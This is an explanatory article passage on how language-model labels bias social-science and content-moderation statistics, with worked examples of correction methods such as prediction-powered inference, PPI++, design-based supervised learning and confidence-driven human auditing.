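The team had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 social science datasets, using at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The team then split the texts into pairs of groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump", and formed 2,361 hypotheses that a label is more common in one group than in the other. They tested every hypothesis with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt.

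| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reversed a difference that human labels showed | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models tested. On the three hate speech tasks, GPT-4o's risk was 26%, 34% and 39%. When its labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was still off by about 40% on average.

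Random labels produced far fewer false differences than GPT-4o's labels did. Random mistakes fall evenly on both groups, so this is good evidence that the models' mistakes fell more heavily on one group.

High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Passing Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test did not guarantee correct conclusions either.

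The 31% figure includes some mild errors. In roughly 34% to 42% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, the estimates from human and model labels did not differ significantly. Many of these results had probably just crossed the usual 5% significance threshold. The models are also several generations old, and about half of the hypotheses came from automatic splits, such as by keyword or text length, that no researcher had proposed.

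### Why prompts matter little on average but a lot in a single study

Baumann and colleagues also looked for features that predict a wrong conclusion. Together, these features explained 15% of the variation. Two features of the prompt, whether it included examples and how detailed it was, accounted for less than 1% of that 15%.

Neither type of prompt was much safer on average across thousands of hypotheses, but rewording a prompt can still correct the conclusion about one hypothesis and spoil the conclusion about another, leaving the average risk unchanged. The analysis also counted accuracy separately, so it attributed any benefit from a prompt that raised accuracy to accuracy, not to the type of prompt.

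A researcher who wants a particular result needs only one combination of model and prompt that produces it. Among the seven best models, a single combination found a false difference about 27% of the time, but at least one combination found a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a real one. With all 18 models, that share rose to 94.4%. When there was a real difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one found a difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

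Readers of the finished study would see only the chosen combination of model and prompt, which would look reasonable. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report results from every combination they tried. This makes cherry-picking harder but does not correct a bias that all the combinations share.

### The basic correction

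A random sample of human labels can correct the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method whose simplest case survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator. The model labels every item, people label a random sample, and the sample shows how far the model's total is off:

corrected share = model's share over all items + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

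Each label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model flags 12% of 100,000 posts, and people check 500 of them at random:

| | People flag | People do not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model flags | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Model does not flag | 10 | 435 | 445 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

People flag 8% of the sample and the model flags 11%, so the average difference is −3 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%. The margin of error for a 95% interval is

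1.96 × √(variance of (human − model) / n + variance of model labels / N)

where n is the 500 checked posts and N is the 100,000 posts the model labelled. The difference between the human and model labels is −1 on 25 posts, 1 on 10 and 0 on the rest. Its average square is 35/500 = 0.07, and subtracting the square of its average (0.03² = 0.0009) gives a variance of 0.0691. The first term is therefore 0.0691/500, or about 0.000138. The second adds only about 0.000001, because N is so large. The margin is 2.3 percentage points.

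The human labels alone would give an estimate of 8%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500), or 2.4 points. The model's labels matched the human labels on 93% of the sample, but adding 100,000 model labels narrowed the margin by less than a tenth of a point.

The correction barely helps here because violations are uncommon. For a rare label, the variance of the human labels is roughly the prevalence (here 8%), while the variance of the difference between model and human labels is roughly the share of posts on which they disagree (7%). The correction therefore narrows the interval only if disagreements are rarer than violations, which happens when the model's correct flags outnumber its false alarms (precision above about 50%). Here precision is 55%. With a model like GPT-5.1 on ordinary tweets, where precision was very low, the correction would give a wider interval than the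 human labels alone.

### Weighting the model's labels

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the model's labels only as much weight as they deserve. The estimate becomes

human share on the sample + λ × (model's share over all items − model's share on the sample)

With λ at 1 this is the basic correction, and with λ at 0 it ignores the model. When N is much larger than n, the best value is close to the covariance of the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model labels. In the example, that is

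λ = (0.06 − 0.08 × 0.11) / (0.11 × 0.89) = 0.0512 / 0.0979, or about 0.52

The estimate is now 8% + 0.52 × 1 point, or about 8.5%, with a margin of 1.9 points. Without the model, people would have to label about 780 posts to reach that margin. In large samples, the weighted estimate is essentially never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

Both versions assume that the checked posts are a random sample of the same collection and that the team did not use them to develop its prompt. Using them this way would probably make the correction too small.

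The same method could correct counts from the vocabularies that Claude filtered. For example, 1,194 English entries carry the label "ethnicity", but that count mostly reflects Claude's labels. Blind expert labels for a random tenth of the entries would have been enough to estimate how many should carry it.

### Comparing groups and choosing which posts to check

Egami and colleagues designed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for studies that relate labels to other facts, such as whether hate speech varies with the writer's political party. A small statistical model first learns to predict the human label from the language model's label and any other available information. It learns only from checked posts, and never from the group of posts it is about to predict. Each post then gets a corrected value:

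corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being checked

For a post that nobody checked, the corrected value is the prediction. If a post has a prediction of 0.3 and a one-in-ten chance of being checked, its corrected value is 0.3 + 0.7/0.1 = 7.3 when a person checks it and finds a violation, and 0.3 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.7 when the person finds none. These values make no sense for a single post, but they average out correctly over many posts, and a researcher can use them in an ordinary regression.

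Posts can have different chances of being sampled, as long as each chance is known and above zero. A team can therefore check more posts from a small community, for instance. But it needs the whole collection at the start, and the correction is only as good as the human labels.

Adding model labels to human ones reduces error more when the model is more accurate. Egami and colleagues used an older open model, flan-ul2, with 100 human labels per task to estimate how common each category was. For misinformation, where the model was 78% accurate, the typical error fell from 5.0 percentage points with human labels alone to 4.3 with both. For toxicity, where it was 57% accurate, the error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9, about the same reduction as four more human labels would give. When the model's labels were used without correction, the toxicity estimate was off by about 35 points.

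Gligorić and colleagues' method, confidence-driven inference, directs human checking towards the posts that the model is most likely to have labelled wrongly. The model gives each post a label and a confidence score. As people check posts, software estimates how the scores relate to actual errors, and sets each post's chance of being checked in proportion to the square root of its expected squared error. The final estimate of the count or statistic corrects for these unequal chances and weights the model's labels.

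The table shows how much the model's labels added to 500 human ones. A gain of 30% means that the estimate was as precise as one from 650 human labels. The last column used a random sample and gave the model's labels full weight:

| Quantity estimated | Confidence-driven | Random sample, full weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effect of hedging words on politeness | 30% | −17% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 319% | −8% |
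| Effect of words like "proven" on stance | 103% | 14% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% |

The two methods differ in sampling and weighting, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from choosing posts by confidence. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's stated confidence is misleading, uneven sampling can be worse than a plain random sample. This matters for moderation because Casanova and colleagues found that models stayed just as confident when they had the wrong definition of hate speech. The method also assumes that the team can get a human label for any post it selects and that the kind of text does not change over time.

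### The cost in missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tested both methods on their own hypotheses. Without a correction, analyses that mixed human and model labels found a difference in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed. Confidence-driven inference lowered this rate to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrected analyses missed many more real differences, and their miss rate was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected mix.

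Part of this loss of statistical power is unavoidable. The uncorrected analysis treats thousands of model labels as human labels, so its intervals are too narrow and it reports many differences, both real and false. A corrected interval includes the uncertainty from having only 100 or 1,000 human labels, which are too few to detect small differences.

With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels, including the corrections. This seems to conflict with the theory that well-weighted model labels do no harm. One likely explanation is that the theory applies to large samples, while many of the study's categories were rare. When there were few examples, some calculations became unstable and the team had to use human labels alone.

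The datasets were also small, with no more than about 10,000 texts each. 1,000 human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, so the model's labels could add little information. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a platform with 1,000 human labels and 100 million posts.

### Using probabilities instead of single labels

Two papers from November 2026 try to get more from each human label. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B give a probability for each category. A single label would be the same at a probability of 0.51 as at 0.99, although people are more likely to agree with the model at 0.99.

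One of their three tests used 2,974 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech collection to compare how common hate speech was on Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. The table gives the typical error of the estimated differences, in percentage points. With 300 human labels and no model, the error was 5.23 points.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction, single labels | 4.86 | 5.51 | 3.26 |
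| Basic correction, single labels | 5.99 | 5.67 | 6.25 |
| Basic correction, probabilities | 5.78 | 4.84 | 5.62 |
| Design-based correction, single labels | 4.86 | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| Design-based correction, probabilities | 4.81 | 4.66 | 4.78 |

With single labels, the basic correction did worse than human labels alone for all three models, even though they were recent. Using probabilities instead improved both corrections for every model, on this dataset and the other two. The improvement was small with the design-based method. At half the number of human labels, using probabilities reduced the human labels needed by about 6% with Sonnet 5 and by almost nothing with Luna. But probabilities take little effort to collect and store, so a team that may later publish statistics should keep them.

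Qwen's uncorrected labels had the smallest error of all because their bias happened to be smaller than the random error from having only 300 human labels. A team could not know this without human labels to compare against, and labelling more posts with the model would not remove the bias. With more human labels, the corrected estimates would eventually become more accurate than the uncorrected ones.

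### Auditing as posts arrive

A platform that checks posts continuously may want to stop as soon as its estimate is precise enough or shows a change. Ordinary 95% intervals do not account for this early stopping. If a team runs a standard test at ten evenly spaced points as data accumulate, and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false alarm is about 19% instead of 5%.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for constructing confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops collecting human labels. As each item arrives, software uses the models' labels to set the item's chance of a human check, which is higher when the human label is harder to predict. Every item's chance must be known and above a fixed minimum. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the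 better of two chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

Being able to stop at any time requires more human labels. With a sample size fixed in advance, about 385 randomly sampled labels are enough for an ordinary 95% interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points on any yes-or-no question. The stop-at-any-time method also assumes that the items come from an unchanging source, so its guarantee no longer holds if prevalence rises during the audit, as it might on a live platform.

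### When human labels alone are the better buy

Model labels save more human labels when they correlate more closely with human ones. With the best weighting and many unchecked posts, the share saved is roughly the square of the correlation. For yes-or-no labels, the correlation is close to Cohen's kappa if the model and people flag at similar rates:

| Kappa between model and people | Human labels saved |
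|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 64% |

Many of the kappas for hate speech and toxicity in the studies above were between 0.25 and 0.6, so the savings would often be modest.

The team must also pay for the model's labels, unless it already has them. Thomas and colleagues estimate that a human label costs roughly a hundred times as much as a model label. At that ratio, labelling 100,000 posts with a model costs as much as 1,000 human labels. In the worked example, those model labels saved only about 280 human labels, so a team that needed just one overall figure should have spent the money on human labels instead. Labelling fewer posts with the model would have been a better compromise. Model labels on 5,000 other random posts would cost as much as 50 human labels and would make the 500 human labels as informative as about 750.

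Using only human labels also makes sense when the collection is small, when the model agrees poorly with people, or when a new claim would do harm if it were false. Model labels are more useful when the platform already has them for every post, when human labels come from expensive specialists, or when the team wants a new estimate every day. Comparing groups still requires enough human labels from each group, because the model may make different errors in each.

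When violations are very rare, a small random sample contains far too few of them for a useful estimate, with or without a correction. At the 0.29% prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues found, 500 random posts would contain one or two hateful ones. The model can help much more by setting each post's chance of being checked, as at Pinterest.
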